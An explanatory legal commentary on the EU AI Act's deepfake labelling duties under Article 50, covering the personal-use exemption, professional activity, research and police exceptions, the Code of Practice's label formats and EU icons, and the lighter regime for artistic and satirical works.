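Article 2(10) exempts individuals who use AI in a "purely personal, non-professional activity" from the Act's obligations for deployers. The exemption clearly covers deepfakes on a family Christmas card. It is less clear whether it covers a private citizen who posts a political deepfake publicly, and the Commission changed its position on this between May and July.

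In its May draft, the European Commission said that a person who generates a deepfake of the town's mayor to criticise local policy and shares it publicly on social media has to label it. The Commission reasoned that publishing a deepfake that might affect public discourse on a matter of public interest is not "purely personal". Under the draft, the exclusion for personal use does not cover criminal activities either, even if the person seeks no economic benefit.

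The final version omits the mayor example, the public-discourse test and the sentence about crime. The European Commission now lists individuals acting in their personal capacity to generate deepfakes "disseminated on social media" among the excluded uses, and repeats this on its questions-and-answers page. It does not explain the change, but the person with the mayor video no longer seems to need a label.

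Commentary on the draft can therefore mislead readers now. *AI Transparency*, from the German news site heise online, says that private content that can influence political opinion needs a label once it appears on social platforms. Bird & Bird, in a commentary published by Conventus Law, calls the exclusion "narrower than it reads" and cites the mayor. Both describe the May text correctly, but the Commission has since abandoned that position.

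There was a reasonable case for the draft. The word "purely" in Article 2(10) ought to have some effect, and a public attack on an elected official is not purely personal in any ordinary sense. The duty is also meant to protect democratic debate, and a faked confession by a mayor misleads voters just as much if an unpaid neighbour made it. Data protection law offers some support too. It exempts "purely personal or household" activity, but the Court of Justice has held that this exemption does not cover publishing other people's data on the internet for anyone to see.

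The analogy with data protection is imperfect, however, because the AI Act contrasts personal with professional activity, whereas the household exemption also suggests a contrast between private and public life. The definition of a deployer in Article 3(4) likewise excludes "personal non-professional activity", without the word "purely", so the person with the mayor video may not be a deployer at all, however one reads Article 2(10).

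The drafting history also supports applying Article 2(10) as written. According to the law firm Allen & Overy's *The Council of the EU adopts an approach*, the Council's 2022 negotiating position excluded non-professional use by individuals from the Act, except for the transparency obligations. The adopted text contains no such exception. Because the legislature considered the exception and left it out, it is difficult to restore it through interpretation.

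The draft was also impractical because it made deployer status depend on the subject and possible effect of a person's content, when it should depend on the capacity in which they act. Almost any deepfake of a politician "may" affect public discourse. A private person would have had to predict that effect before posting and risk a fine if they were wrong, and some would have kept legitimate criticism to themselves. The final reading fits the Act better, although it protects viewers less and the Court of Justice could still reject it.

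The think tank Interface had asked for the opposite change on criminal conduct. In its consultation response, it welcomed the draft's position that crimes are not purely personal, and asked the Commission to confirm that this included non-consensual sexual deepfakes, even in private chats and without any economic benefit. It was concerned about people who use such images to threaten or coerce someone. The Commission instead deleted the sentence the request relied on.

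Interface was right that the harm is serious, but a labelling duty would do little about it. Sending someone an intimate deepfake to blackmail them is still blackmail if the deepfake is labelled, and the victim already knows that the scene never happened. The draft's reasoning was also weak, since a jealous former partner may commit a crime for entirely personal reasons. The exclusion in Article 2(10) does not affect other laws, including criminal and data protection law, which can still apply to private individuals.

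The change does more harm when a deepfake is lawful, or when its illegality is hard to establish quickly. A private citizen can post a realistic video of a candidate withdrawing from an election, or of an explosion at a railway station, without breaching Article 50(4). A broadcaster that then shows the video is not a deployer either, because it had no authority over the AI system. Media law or professional rules may require the broadcaster to add a label, but Article 50(4) does not require anyone to do so. The provider's machine-readable mark may still be in the file, but viewers cannot see it.

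The exclusion in Article 2(10) covers only natural persons, so a residents' association that posts the mayor video under its own name cannot rely on it. People who use AI on behalf of a professional deployer cannot rely on it either. If a political party's press office asks a volunteer to make the video, the party probably has to label it, even though the volunteer is unpaid.

### When a hobby becomes professional

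According to the European Commission, an activity is professional if it regularly brings a person an economic benefit, or if it is otherwise part of a business, trade, occupation or freelance work. The Commission used the same test in May, but it matters more now because, without the public-discourse test, whether an individual has to label will often depend on whether they make money from the activity.

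Suppose a student makes deepfakes of football managers giving press conferences that never took place. The exclusion applies as long as the student earns nothing, however many people watch. A single €50 gift from a fan probably changes nothing, because it is not regular. Once the student joins a platform's revenue-sharing scheme and receives money every month, the activity is professional and each new deepfake needs a label. The Commission sets no minimum amount, so €20 a month may be enough. It also refers to an economic benefit rather than cash, so regular gifts of football boots would presumably count.

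It is less clear whether the student's older videos need labels. The duty concerns the use of an AI system, and the student was not a deployer when making them, which suggests that they do not. But the videos may now bring in money every day. The Commission does not address this point, so labelling them is safer.

Someone with a job can still make a deepfake in a personal capacity, as when a dentist makes one for a friend's birthday. Posts on accounts that mix personal and professional content are harder to classify. If a cook who lives off recipe videos posts a deepfake of the mayor on the same channel, an authority could reasonably treat it as part of the business. The post has nothing to do with food, but it may attract viewers to a channel that earns money. The cook would have a better argument that the post was personal if it were on a separate account that earns nothing.

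Under this test, someone who earns €20 a month from videos has to label a deepfake of the mayor that 200 people watch, while an unpaid enthusiast with a million followers can post the same video without a label. Regular income is a reasonable sign that a person ought to know the rules of a trade, but a poor guide to how many viewers a deepfake will mislead.

### Police, researchers and open-source users

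Article 50(4) does not require a label where the law authorises the use of a deepfake to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute criminal offences. In the European Commission's view, the authorising law must specify the purposes and circumstances of permitted use and contain safeguards for other people's rights, but it need not name a particular AI system. Public authorities other than the police can also rely on the exception, because it depends on what the authority is doing. A police investigator who clones a voice to infiltrate a fraud ring may be exempt, but the same force must label a deepfake it makes with the same tool for a recruitment campaign.

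Article 2(6) also excludes from the Act AI systems specifically developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, along with their output. The Commission confirms that this can cover deepfakes. Without the exclusion, a psychologist testing whether people can recognise a deepfake would have to tell them beforehand that it was fake. If the university later uses a clip from the study to advertise its courses, the exclusion no longer applies.

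The exclusion is less certain to apply when the psychologist uses a commercial image generator, as many researchers would. That system was not developed solely for research, so on a strict reading the exclusion does not apply. The Commission refers more generally to output "used in the context of scientific research", which suggests a broader view, but in its example the researchers develop their own system. A separate exclusion in Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a start-up that tests its unreleased face-swapping tool on the public cannot rely on this exclusion to avoid labelling.

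Deployers have to label deepfakes even if they make them with open-source AI systems. Article 2(12) excludes many AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, but not those that fall under Article 50. Developers who release only a component, such as a model that is not itself an AI system, have no marking duty under Article 50(2). A company that builds such a model into its own generator and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider, so it has the marking duty as well as the labelling duty.

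## What must the label look like, and when must it appear?

Article 50(5) of the AI Act requires labels to be clear, distinguishable and accessible, and to appear no later than a person's first exposure to the deepfake. It doesn't prescribe any wording, symbol, size or duration. The Commission's Guidelines and the Code add detail but contain almost no numbers, so deployers still have to judge whether a particular label works.

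### Labels that people can miss

In paragraph 142 of the Guidelines, the Commission treats a label as clear if people can notice, understand and access it, and as distinguishable if they can easily tell it apart from other information and its surroundings. A sentence about AI in the middle of a long photo credit may be easy to understand but not distinguishable. If the foreseeable audience includes children or people with disabilities, they must be able to understand the label too. For content aimed at children, the Commission expects short, simple notices in an official language of the country.

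A label fails if people can easily overlook it under normal conditions. The Commission's examples are information that appears only in a manual, under layers of menus, or in terms of use that people seldom read. A media company therefore can't meet the duty with a clause on its website saying that some of its videos use AI. Metadata also fails. Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026), an article for web designers, adds the examples of a barely visible icon, a footer note and a label that flashes for a second. All three would probably fail the Commission's test.

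### First exposure happens once for each person

In paragraph 143, the Commission counts first exposure separately for each person, so the label must still be there for someone who first sees a video three months after its publication. The duty also applies to each deepfake separately. A channel that labels Monday's video must also label Tuesday's, even if the same people watch both. For chatbots, by contrast, one notice at the start of a session can be enough.

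Deployers may inform people before the deepfake begins. But if they can foresee that some people will miss the beginning, an opening notice is not enough, and they should repeat the disclosure later where possible. For example, if a broadcaster streams a two-hour discussion in which an AI-generated double stands in for a guest, a viewer who joins after 20 minutes has missed the opening notice and has no reason to doubt that the guest is there.

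The Act's wording firmly supports this reading. Article 50(5) refers to the people concerned and their first exposure, and the latecomer is first exposed 20 minutes into the stream.

### What signatories of the Code promise

Section 2 of the final Code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), turns these general standards into measures for deployers. Signatories must carry out the measures introduced by "will", while those introduced by "encouraged" or "may" are voluntary. According to the Code, a deployer needs to meet the "will" measures to comply with Article 50(4) or (5), but that can't be literally true of deployers that have not signed, since they may comply in other ways.

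The European Commission maintains on its questions-and-answers page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, that the Code of the same name adds nothing to the Act's obligations. Some of the Code's measures are hard to reconcile with that claim. For example, the main element of a signatory's visual label must be the capital letters "AI". A broadcaster that writes "This scene is artificial and never happened" across the picture has told viewers what Article 50(4) requires but has not followed the Code. The better view is that non-signatories may choose other words if they can show that the result is clear, while signatories have promised to use the acronym.

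Signatories to the Code must include the acronym wherever a visual label is possible. The European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the Code wrongly suggests that this is optional, describing icons or labels "possibly accompanied by an acronym". Signatories may add further information, such as whether AI generated the content or only modified it. They may also choose the label's size, colour and typeface, as long as people can read and recognise it.

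The acronym must be in English unless national language law prohibits this. In Slovenia, where the usual abbreviation for artificial intelligence is "UI", the communications regulator AKOS has published its own icons in *A set of icons in the Slovenian language for labelling content*. A Slovenian deployer that has not signed the Code can use them freely. A signatory would first have to check whether Slovenian law prevents it from using the English letters, but it can add an explanation in Slovenian either way.

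### Images, video and sound

Signatories must embed the label in the content or use an equivalent, such as an overlay that looks like part of the picture. People must be able to recognise the label at once, without clicking or paying sustained attention. It must stay visible long enough for them to notice it, stand out against any background, and be separate from other elements on the screen. The remaining rules depend on the format.

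| Format | What signatories must do | What they may add or do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Place the label where nothing covers it, for example in the top right corner | State whether AI generated or modified the image, and what it changed |
| Video, recorded or live | Show the label at the start, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals | Keep the label on screen throughout the video or its fake part |
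| Audio without a screen | Open with a short spoken disclaimer, and repeat a reminder after interruptions and, where appropriate, at regular intervals | Add a tone, or use a recognisable sound instead of speech if they explain it to listeners |
| Audio with a screen | Give the spoken disclaimer and also show a visual label | State on the screen what AI changed |
| Deepfake used only inside an organisation | Inform staff clearly before they see or hear it | Put the notice in the software or the room instead of in the content |

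The Code does not define "regular intervals", so even an hourly label could count as regular, though it would miss most of the people who join a livestream late. The Code's reasons for repeating the label are that people start watching at different times and that others take screenshots or cut out fragments. Only a permanent label appears in every screenshot. The Code encourages but does not require one, though for live video probably nothing else would reliably inform everyone.

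For audio, the spoken disclaimer may be in the language of the recording or in English. But signatories must also take account of their audience's language skills, and the Commission expects people to understand the label easily, so English is safe only for an audience that knows it. The Code contains no model sentence, but something like "The voice in this recording was made with AI" would probably be enough.

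Signatories may replace the spoken label with an "earcon", a short sound with a fixed meaning, until a task force set up under the Code develops a common one for the EU. Signatories that use an earcon have to explain it through information campaigns or repeated notices. Listeners who miss the explanation won't know what the sound means, so speech is the simpler choice.

Under the rule for internal use, a company whose chief executive congratulates employees through a realistic avatar could put a notice on the intranet page, above the play button, and leave the video unmarked. If it later posts the video publicly, it has to add a label to the picture.

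Mixed formats, such as real footage with a cloned voice, are less straightforward. The Code's design rules require a spoken disclaimer only where a visual label is impossible, which suggests that a label on the picture is enough. Its placement rules, however, call for an "audio deep fake" to carry both a spoken disclaimer and, when a screen is available, a visual label. Which rule applies depends on whether the video is a visual deepfake or an audio deepfake with pictures.

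The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content*, the web page where deployers can download the official icons, supports the lighter reading. It includes an example of a deepfake video with the written label "voices generated with" followed by the AI icon, and does not mention a spoken notice. A signatory could reasonably rely on this example, although a spoken notice would still help people who listen without looking.

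The Code also covers AI-written text on matters of public interest. The label for such text belongs near the headline or in a note at the beginning, and it can be limited to the part that AI wrote. Signatories that want to use the exception for human review need a policy that sets out who has editorial responsibility and how review works, but they don't have to record each review. Media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures. A separate commitment allows less intrusive placement of labels for deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or similar works.

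### Accessibility

The Act requires labels to meet "applicable" accessibility requirements, and the Commission takes this to mean that Article 50 creates no new ones. Deployers have to check whether they fall under existing law, mainly the European Accessibility Act, which applies to certain products and services, and the Web Accessibility Directive, which applies to public bodies' websites and apps.

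The Code lists measures including high contrast, compatibility with screen readers, audio descriptions of visual labels, and vibration alerts for people with hearing impairments. A screen reader can't read an icon embedded in a photograph, so a blind visitor will not learn of the label unless the page also describes it in text. Vibration alerts are harder to provide. A company that builds its own app may be able to make a phone vibrate before a deepfake plays, but a podcaster who only uploads a sound file usually can't. A written notice on the screen would also tell a person with a hearing impairment more than a vibration does.

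### Checking and correcting labels

Signatories also commit to internal procedures proportionate to their size and resources. They must document how they label content, and those that regularly make deepfakes need a way to check that the labels are present and correct. A large broadcaster might add a check before publication, while a two-person studio could probably use a page of instructions and a few examples.

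Staff and contractors who apply labels or supervise compliance must know about the duty. The Code encourages formal training but does not require it, and signatories can decide its form and frequency. The Code suggests teaching people when a label is necessary, how to add one and how to correct a mistake.

The Code likewise only encourages signatories to give outsiders, such as fact-checkers, a channel for reporting missing labels. But if someone sends a substantiated report, signatories must review it and correct any breach "without undue delay", which the Code doesn't define in days. If a video is spreading quickly, most viewers would already have seen it before a correction made a week later.

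Software could prevent some of these mistakes. In Section 1, the Code encourages providers of generative AI systems to offer an option that adds a visible or audible label as soon as the system produces the content. The deployer decides whether to use it and remains responsible for the result. For example, a label that is legible on a full-size image may become illegible when the deployer shrinks the image to a thumbnail.

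### The EU icons

The Commission offers three free icons. The basic one shows the letters "AI", and the other two add the word "GENERATED" or "MODIFIED". Each comes in black, white and a half-transparent version of both colours. Deployers may use them without crediting the Commission, or design their own.

According to the Commission's icon page, "GENERATED" is for content that AI made entirely, with no human-created elements or human editorial control apart from the prompt. "MODIFIED" is for existing human-made content that AI has partly changed, such as a real photograph in which a politician's face has replaced the original, or a picture of an empty flat to which AI has added furniture. The basic icon is for any deepfake and is useful for deployers who want to add their own words.

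Some content fits neither of the more specific icons. When a cloned voice reads a speech, "GENERATED" does not quite apply if a person wrote the script. "MODIFIED" is inaccurate too, because AI has not altered an existing recording. The basic icon with the words "voice generated" fits better.

Deployers must label deepfakes, but they do not have to use the icons to do so. The European Commission warns that an icon does not by itself establish compliance. A deployer that places the correct icon behind the video player's controls has still breached the duty.

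The Code's annex reports that user tests in several member states influenced the design. People noticed all the tested icons well, but versions with a word such as "modified" were significantly clearer and more noticeable. The annex gives no sample sizes or scores, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Even so, the result makes it surprising that the Code requires only the two letters.

PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* reports a possible explanation from the law firm Bird & Bird. Copyright protects human authorship, so a company that must label a picture "generated" might seem to admit that nobody owns it. The Commission has since addressed part of this concern by stating in the Guidelines that a label does not in itself affect whether a work qualifies for copyright. An opponent in a copyright dispute could still use the label as evidence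 of how the company made the picture.

The icon page is stricter than the Code about reshared and downloaded content. PPC Land reports that the page requires the icon to remain visible in both cases. The Code permits an overlay, which disappears if someone downloads the underlying file, and signatories need only make their best effort to account for further distribution. The page describes its rules as a summary of the Code, so the Code should prevail for signatories. Embedding the label in the file satisfies both the page and the Code.

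### How the drafts changed

Six independent experts led the drafting of the Code, which began in September 2025 and involved more than 187 participants. The first draft appeared that December. *Tech Policy Press' What the EU's New AI Code of Practice Means for Labeling Deepfakes* describes a system that uses a common icon and adds disclaimers for particular formats. Live video needed a disclaimer at the beginning and an icon that stayed on screen.

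The common icon did not exist yet, so the draft proposed a two-letter acronym such as "AI" as a stopgap. The legal news site JD Supra, in *JD Supra's EU AI Act*, doubted that a common icon would gain much support. The acronym became the core of the final rule. JD Supra also notes that the first draft covered seemingly small alterations, such as colour changes that affect a person's skin tone. The final Code has no such list, so which edits matter depends on the definition of a deepfake.

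The first draft also distinguished AI-generated from AI-assisted content. The experts removed this classification from the second draft, of 5 March 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), the changes respond to feedback from hundreds of participants and observers and are intended to give signatories more flexibility and reduce their burden. The second draft also contained sample icons and proposed a task force to develop an interactive icon.

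The final version, published on 10 June, partly restored the distinction through the words "GENERATED" and "MODIFIED", which are voluntary. This seems a sensible compromise, because a newspaper can tell readers that only the background of a photograph is artificial, while a deployer that can't decide whether its work is generated or modified can label it without choosing. The task force is still due to develop an audio version of the icon and an interactive layer that could show what AI changed.

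The final Code is weaker on live video than the first draft. The draft called for a persistent icon ("where feasible", according to JD Supra), but the Code requires only a label at the start, repeats after interruptions and, where possible, regular repeats. This gives broadcasters more freedom, but viewers who join between labels can miss them.

*Tech Policy Press' The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained* calls the final Code considerably more detailed and operational than the first draft. This fits the Commission's emphasis on flexibility, because the experts dropped a classification that deployers would have struggled to apply and added practical instructions on where to place the label. The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years, so the rules may change again.

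### One clip in three places

Suppose a city's public transport operator makes a 40-second clip in October 2026. It shows real footage of the mayor walking through a tram depot. A clone of the mayor's voice announces that line 4 will close for a month. The mayor approved the script but never recorded it, so the clip is a deepfake even though the announcement is true.

On social media, the clip starts playing as soon as a user scrolls to it, often without sound. Someone who only reads the subtitles would miss a spoken notice, and a notice in the text of the post might be hidden until the user taps to expand it. The operator should put the label in the picture from the first frame, using the words "Mayor's voice generated with" and the basic icon. The Code suggests the top right corner, but the operator should check that the app's own buttons don't cover it. Because the clip is short, keeping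 the label there for all 40 seconds is easier than deciding when to repeat it, and the label will appear in any screenshot. If the operator relies on the social network's labelling tool instead, the label may be adequate there but will probably be lost if the clip is reposted elsewhere.

The operator can use the same labelled file on its website. If it instead uses an unlabelled file and writes a sentence under the video player, the sentence disappears when a visitor switches to full screen. A signatory that did this would also breach the Code, which for ordinary deepfakes requires a label on the content or an overlay that appears to be on it. An operator that has not signed might argue that a prominent sentence directly above the player satisfies the Act, but that is an unnecessary risk. As a public body, the operator may also have to make the page accessible. A blind visitor hears only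 what sounds like the mayor, so the operator should describe the label in text that a screen reader can find before the play button. A spoken notice at the start of the clip would be better still.

The operator uses 25 seconds of the cloned voice, without the pictures, in the middle of a half-hour episode of its monthly podcast. Listeners can't see the label on the video, so someone has to say, immediately before the extract, that AI generated the mayor's voice. A notice at the start of the episode would not be enough, because people who skip ahead would miss it and the Code requires the disclaimer at the beginning of the deepfake itself. Repeating the disclaimer within the 25 seconds would be excessive, unless an advertisement interrupts the extract. If the podcast app has a screen, a signatory to the Code also has to show a visual label, for example in the artwork for that chapter. A line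 in the episode notes would not be enough, because many listeners never open them.

A local journalist who uses the same 25 seconds in a different podcast is not a deployer and has no duty to label them. The placement of the operator's spoken notice may determine whether the journalist's listeners learn that the voice is artificial. A notice at the start of the clip is easy to cut off by accident. If the operator expects journalists to use the recording, it can offer them a separate audio file with the notice directly before the passage they are most likely to quote, and ask them to keep the notice.

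## What lighter rule applies to art, satire and fiction?

If a deepfake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous" work or programme, Article 50(4) still requires the deployer to disclose that the work contains AI-made or AI-altered content. But the deployer may do so in a way that does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work.

Ordinarily, a deployer has to disclose that the content is artificial, so every deepfake needs a label. In a creative work, the deployer only has to disclose "the existence of such generated or manipulated content". A film that makes an actor look younger in three scenes can therefore probably carry a single notice that AI altered some of the performances, without saying which ones. The notice also doesn't have to appear on the picture. Under recital 134, disclosure should allow the work's normal exploitation and preserve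 its quality.

For art, satire and fiction, Article 50(5) still requires a clear and distinguishable disclosure by the time of first exposure, which is awkward for any work that depends on surprise.

### From full exemption to reduced duty

The Commission's 2021 proposal, reproduced in *New EU AI legislation* by the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, would have lifted the duty entirely where the use of a deepfake was "necessary for the exercise of the right to freedom of expression" or of the right to freedom of the arts and sciences, with safeguards for other people. This exemption was broader than the present rule because it covered any kind of expression, including journalism and campaigning, and required no label. It was narrower in that the deployer would have had to show necessity, which is hard to prove about an artistic choice.

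The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a table from December 2023, compares the Commission's proposal with the Council's and the Parliament's versions. The Council replaced the free-expression test with a complete exemption for evidently creative, satirical, artistic or fictional works. The Parliament kept the Commission's exemption and added a limited disclosure duty for such works, naming films and video games. These two provisions fitted together badly, because the limited duty would not have applied to a satirical film that was already exempt on free-expression grounds.

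The draft agreement in the same table kept only the Parliament's limited duty and deleted both exemptions. It also dropped the Parliament's requirement that disclosure in creative works be "clear and visible", and protected the "enjoyment" of a work as well as its display. The adopted Act follows this draft almost word for word.

A deployer can hardly argue that free expression allows it to omit the label, because the legislature removed an exemption for free expression from the draft Act. Recital 134 still mentions freedom of expression and of the arts, but not as grounds for leaving a deepfake unlabelled. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights still binds authorities and courts when they apply the Act, so an artist could challenge a particular fine as disproportionate.

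### A deepfake first, a work of art second

The lighter rule applies only if a work contains a deepfake. If it doesn't, the deployer need not disclose anything under Article 50(4). Whether a work contains a deepfake and whether it qualifies for the lighter rule are easy to confuse, because the audience's expectations are relevant to both.

In paragraph 114 of the Guidelines, the European Commission accepts that AI-made backgrounds, special effects and technical processing in ordinary film production are unlikely to mislead a cinema audience. But fully AI-generated actors, replicas of living or dead actors, de-aging and simulated performances are likely to be deepfakes, even if AI supplies only part of the performance. The lighter rule determines how the producer may disclose them.

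The Commission's examples show how the two steps combine:

| Content | Deepfake? | Lighter regime? |
|---|---|---|
| Real actors in front of an AI-generated prairie | No | Not needed |
| Film with a de-aged actor or a replica of a dead one | Yes | Yes |
| Invented forest or castle in a video game | No | Not needed |
| Video game that simulates a real person | Yes | Yes |
| Replicated voice for a fictional character in an audiobook | No, if nobody is deceived about who is narrating | Not needed |
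| Music in the individual style of an existing artist | Yes | Yes |
| Image that humorously criticises a politician's decisions | Yes | Yes, if the purpose is clear |
| Image of celebrities doing something that never happened, with no satirical or fictional purpose | Yes | No |
| Realistic Holocaust scenes on public social media | Yes | No |

The music example does not fit easily with the definition of a deepfake. A style is not a person, place or event, and an album of new songs that sounds like a famous band does not falsely appear to be anything if its makers release it under their own name. But the Commission counts a person's voice and performances among the things a deepfake can resemble, so the example makes most sense for music that listeners could mistake for the artist's own.

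The video game example has a similar weakness. The Commission refers to "deep fake simulations" of real persons, which assumes that the simulations are deepfakes, and a publisher might dispute that. People who play a football game know they are not watching a match, so a publisher could argue that they expect nothing in it to be authentic and that even a lifelike striker is therefore not a deepfake. The argument is weaker if the game gives the striker a cloned voice and new lines, since players may well believe that the real footballer recorded them.

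The Commission does not explain the Holocaust example, but the setting is probably decisive. In a public feed, a realistic generated scene can look like archive footage, and viewers have no sign that they are watching a drama. Such fakes can distort what people know about the genocide and give deniers an excuse to dismiss genuine photographs. The same scene in a feature film would probably qualify for the lighter regime. A distributor that posted 30 seconds of the film on social media without a title would be wise to use an ordinary label.

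### The five categories

In paragraph 120, the European Commission defines the categories as follows:

- Artistic works are works created for the purpose of art, including music, cinema and the visual arts.
- Creative works involve creative choices, and functional or technical considerations are not their main motivation.
- Satirical works are intended to criticise society, politics, business or public figures through humour, such as irony, mockery or pastiche.
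- Fictional works are cultural works that place people, objects, places or events in an imaginary but lifelike setting.
- Analogous works share core traits with the other categories without fitting neatly into one.

A work needs to fit only one category. The Act also refers to "programmes", which the Commission takes to mean individual items in a broadcaster's schedule or a streaming catalogue. A work can qualify whether or not copyright protects it.

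The definition of creative works is so wide that it could cover even a faked photograph of a burning hospital, since its maker chooses the angle, the light and the colour of the smoke. The definition of satire is narrower than everyday usage, because it requires criticism as well as humour. If a deepfake of a bishop on a skateboard is funny but criticises nobody, its maker would have to rely on one of the other categories.

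Satire is one of the few cases in which the deployer's intention matters. Intention is irrelevant to whether content is a deepfake, but the Commission defines satirical works by what they are "intended" to do. The audience must also be able to recognise the satire.

### When is a work "evidently" creative?

The word "evidently" keeps the categories from covering almost everything, and the European Commission interprets it strictly in paragraph 122. It must be evident to the people exposed to a deepfake that it belongs to one of the categories. If its nature may be unclear or ambiguous to them, the ordinary rules apply. The Commission accepts that the lighter rule protects free expression and the arts, but notes that creative works can still misinform, manipulate and deceive.

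It lists three factors. The first is style, such as exaggeration in satire or a recognisable artistic technique. The second is context, especially whether people associate the platform, medium or venue with art or comedy. The third is what the audience expects, for example from a film, a game or a virtual reality scene.

The Commission does not rank these factors, so strength in one can presumably make up for weakness in another. A sober fake interview with a president may be evident satire in the middle of a weekly comedy programme, even without any exaggeration in its style. The same interview shown as an isolated clip between two news reports would have neither style nor context to mark it as satire. According to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Labelling requirements under the AI Act* (2026), a political parody that viewers clearly recognise as satire does not need an intrusive notice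 in the middle of the picture.

The Commission's May draft excluded content from the lighter rule if it "serves primarily an informative or commercial purpose", Covington reports. The final version excludes content only if its nature is "exclusively" informative or commercial and people can recognise this. Some creative advertisements may therefore qualify.

The Commission largely withdraws this concession for informative content in the same paragraph. If a deepfake is both informative and creative, its informative character "should always prevail", so the deployer has to use an ordinary label. Suppose a documentary shows a replica of a dead chemist reading from her letters. The scene is creative, but viewers also watch it to learn about her, so a line in the opening credits would not be enough.

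Taken literally, this rule would exclude much satire, because satire often tells people something true about its target. For example, a comedy sketch in which a deepfake of the finance minister sings the real budget figures is informative. The Commission is unlikely to have meant to exclude such satire, since its own example of satire criticises policy decisions that a politician has actually taken or supported.

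The wording allows a more sensible reading, because the Commission refers to a deepfake of mixed character and does not mention the work around it. The test would then be whether the deepfake itself presents what it shows as fact. Viewers of the documentary are meant to accept the chemist's voice and manner as hers, but viewers of the sketch are not meant to believe that the minister sings. The Act itself contains no rule that information prevails over creativity, so a court might not apply one.

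### The rights of the people depicted

Under recital 134, the lighter regime is subject to appropriate safeguards for the rights and freedoms of third parties. The European Commission takes this to mean that deployers must still respect data protection and intellectual property law when they rely on the lighter regime. EU data protection law covers only living people, so the family of a dead actor recreated digitally would have to rely on other law, such as national rules that protect a person's image or voice after death, where these exist.

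It is less clear whether a film that violates someone's rights also loses the lighter regime. The 2021 proposal made the safeguards a condition of the exemption in the article itself, but the adopted Act mentions them only in the recital, which cannot add a condition that the article lacks. A producer who uses a deepfake of a dead actor without consent, where national law requires it, may have to pay damages or withdraw the film, but a notice in the opening credits would probably still satisfy Article 50(4).

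### Credits, tickets and packaging

Under Commitment 3 of the European Commission's Code, signatories must still label creative works with the "AI" icon or an equivalent label, and show it long enough for people to notice. But they may choose a place that suits the work, and they do not have to embed the label in the picture.

On websites and in apps, the label may appear beside the video, image or audio player. It can be a small icon that reveals more information when clicked, as long as people can perceive the icon itself without doing anything. For cinemas, exhibitions, festivals and physical media such as discs, signatories may put the notice at the point of entry or sale, for example on a ticket, leaflet or packaging.

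A disclosure on a ticket is a weak way to inform an audience, because if one person books online for a family of five, the other four may never see it. A sign at the entrance to the auditorium or a line in the opening titles would reach nearly everyone without interrupting the film.

The Code also mentions "beginning/ end credits" as a possible place for the disclosure. The same sentence requires disclosure no later than first exposure. Opening credits satisfy this, but end credits appear after the audience has seen the deepfake. The drafters may have meant end credits as an additional notice. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte, a label that appears only at the end was not sufficient under the Commission's May draft either. Following the Code does not prove compliance with the Act, so a studio that relies on end credits alone is taking a risk.

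The Code allows signatories and their trade associations to make these rules more specific by agreeing on good practices for their sector, provided that these are consistent with the Code and available online. Film producers could, for example, agree to use the same sentence in their opening titles, and audiences would soon learn to recognise it.

### What creators and companies wanted

The creative industries were divided over disclosure, and six European federations of composers, writers, screenwriters, directors, actors and musicians wanted more of it. In their *Joint statement from authors’ and performers’ organisations on Artificial Intelligence*, published during the negotiations on the Act, they opposed the Council's exemption for creative works as "ambiguous and pernicious". They saw no compelling need to keep the use of AI secret, and argued that exceptions would make it harder for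 authors and performers to exercise their rights, including the right to be credited. They also wanted films and games to use a person's likeness only with that person's consent.

The federations largely got the disclosure rule they wanted, since the Act exempts no creative work from it. Article 50(4) does not include the consent rule they sought, so an actor who discovers an unauthorised replica has to rely on other laws. The label also does little to credit artists, because a notice that AI generated some of the music does not identify whose songs the system imitated.

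*AI and Copyright*, a position paper from the games publishers' trade association Video Games Europe, argued that creative works should not need labels where users already expect AI-generated content, as in video games, because labels could badly disrupt play. The Commission has addressed much of this concern. Invented scenery needs no label, and for simulations of real people a publisher can put the notice on the packaging or, for a downloaded game, on the loading screen. The association's argument is also incomplete, because players may expect AI somewhere in a game without knowing that a particular athlete never spoke the lines they are hearing.

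Commercial broadcasters objected on free-expression grounds. *AI Principles for Audiovisual Media Services*, a paper by their European association, ACT, calls for restrictions on AI to be proportionate and to take account of how far they interfere with editorial and artistic freedom. It names mandatory labelling under Article 50 as an example of a blanket measure. That is an unfair description of Article 50(4), which covers only deepfakes and certain texts and already treats creative works more leniently. A label also does not stop a broadcaster from showing the content.

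ACT has a better point when it asks for recognition of editorial control. An editor's review can remove the need to label an AI-written article, but not a deepfake in a television drama, because an editor can correct an article's facts but cannot make a cloned face genuine. Still, the broadcasters' concern about artistic freedom is serious where disclosure would spoil the work.

### Satire that has to fool people first

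Deadpan satire is the hardest case. A comedy group that earns its living from online videos might post a deepfake of a housing minister on a social network. In the clip, the minister soberly announces that families on the waiting list for public housing may now rent bus shelters by the night. For 20 seconds this sounds like a terrible but genuine policy. Then the minister offers a discount on shelters without a roof, and viewers realise it is a joke. The group wants them to notice how readily they believed the announcement.

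The clip is very likely a deepfake, because many people on a social network will scroll on before the ending shows that it isn't real. The group could object that the Commission requires deployers to assess content as a whole, including the ending, but that assessment also covers the foreseeable audience.

The clip also fits the Commission's definition of satire, since it uses irony to criticise a politician. It is *evidently* satirical to someone who has watched to the end, but deliberately ambiguous to someone ten seconds in, and the Commission excludes ambiguous content from the lighter regime. The group can point out that Article 50(4) refers to an evidently satirical "work", which suggests judging the finished clip. An authority would reply that people need the information at first exposure, before they can recognise the satire. In an open feed with no other sign of comedy, the authority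 would probably win, and the group would have to show an ordinary label from the first frame.

Winning this argument would not help the group much. Under the lighter rule it could move the label from the picture to a place beside it, but viewers would still have to see the label by the time they started watching, so the joke would still fail. Only a disclosure after the punchline would preserve the joke, and the only support for that in the Code or the Guidelines is the Code's doubtful reference to end credits.

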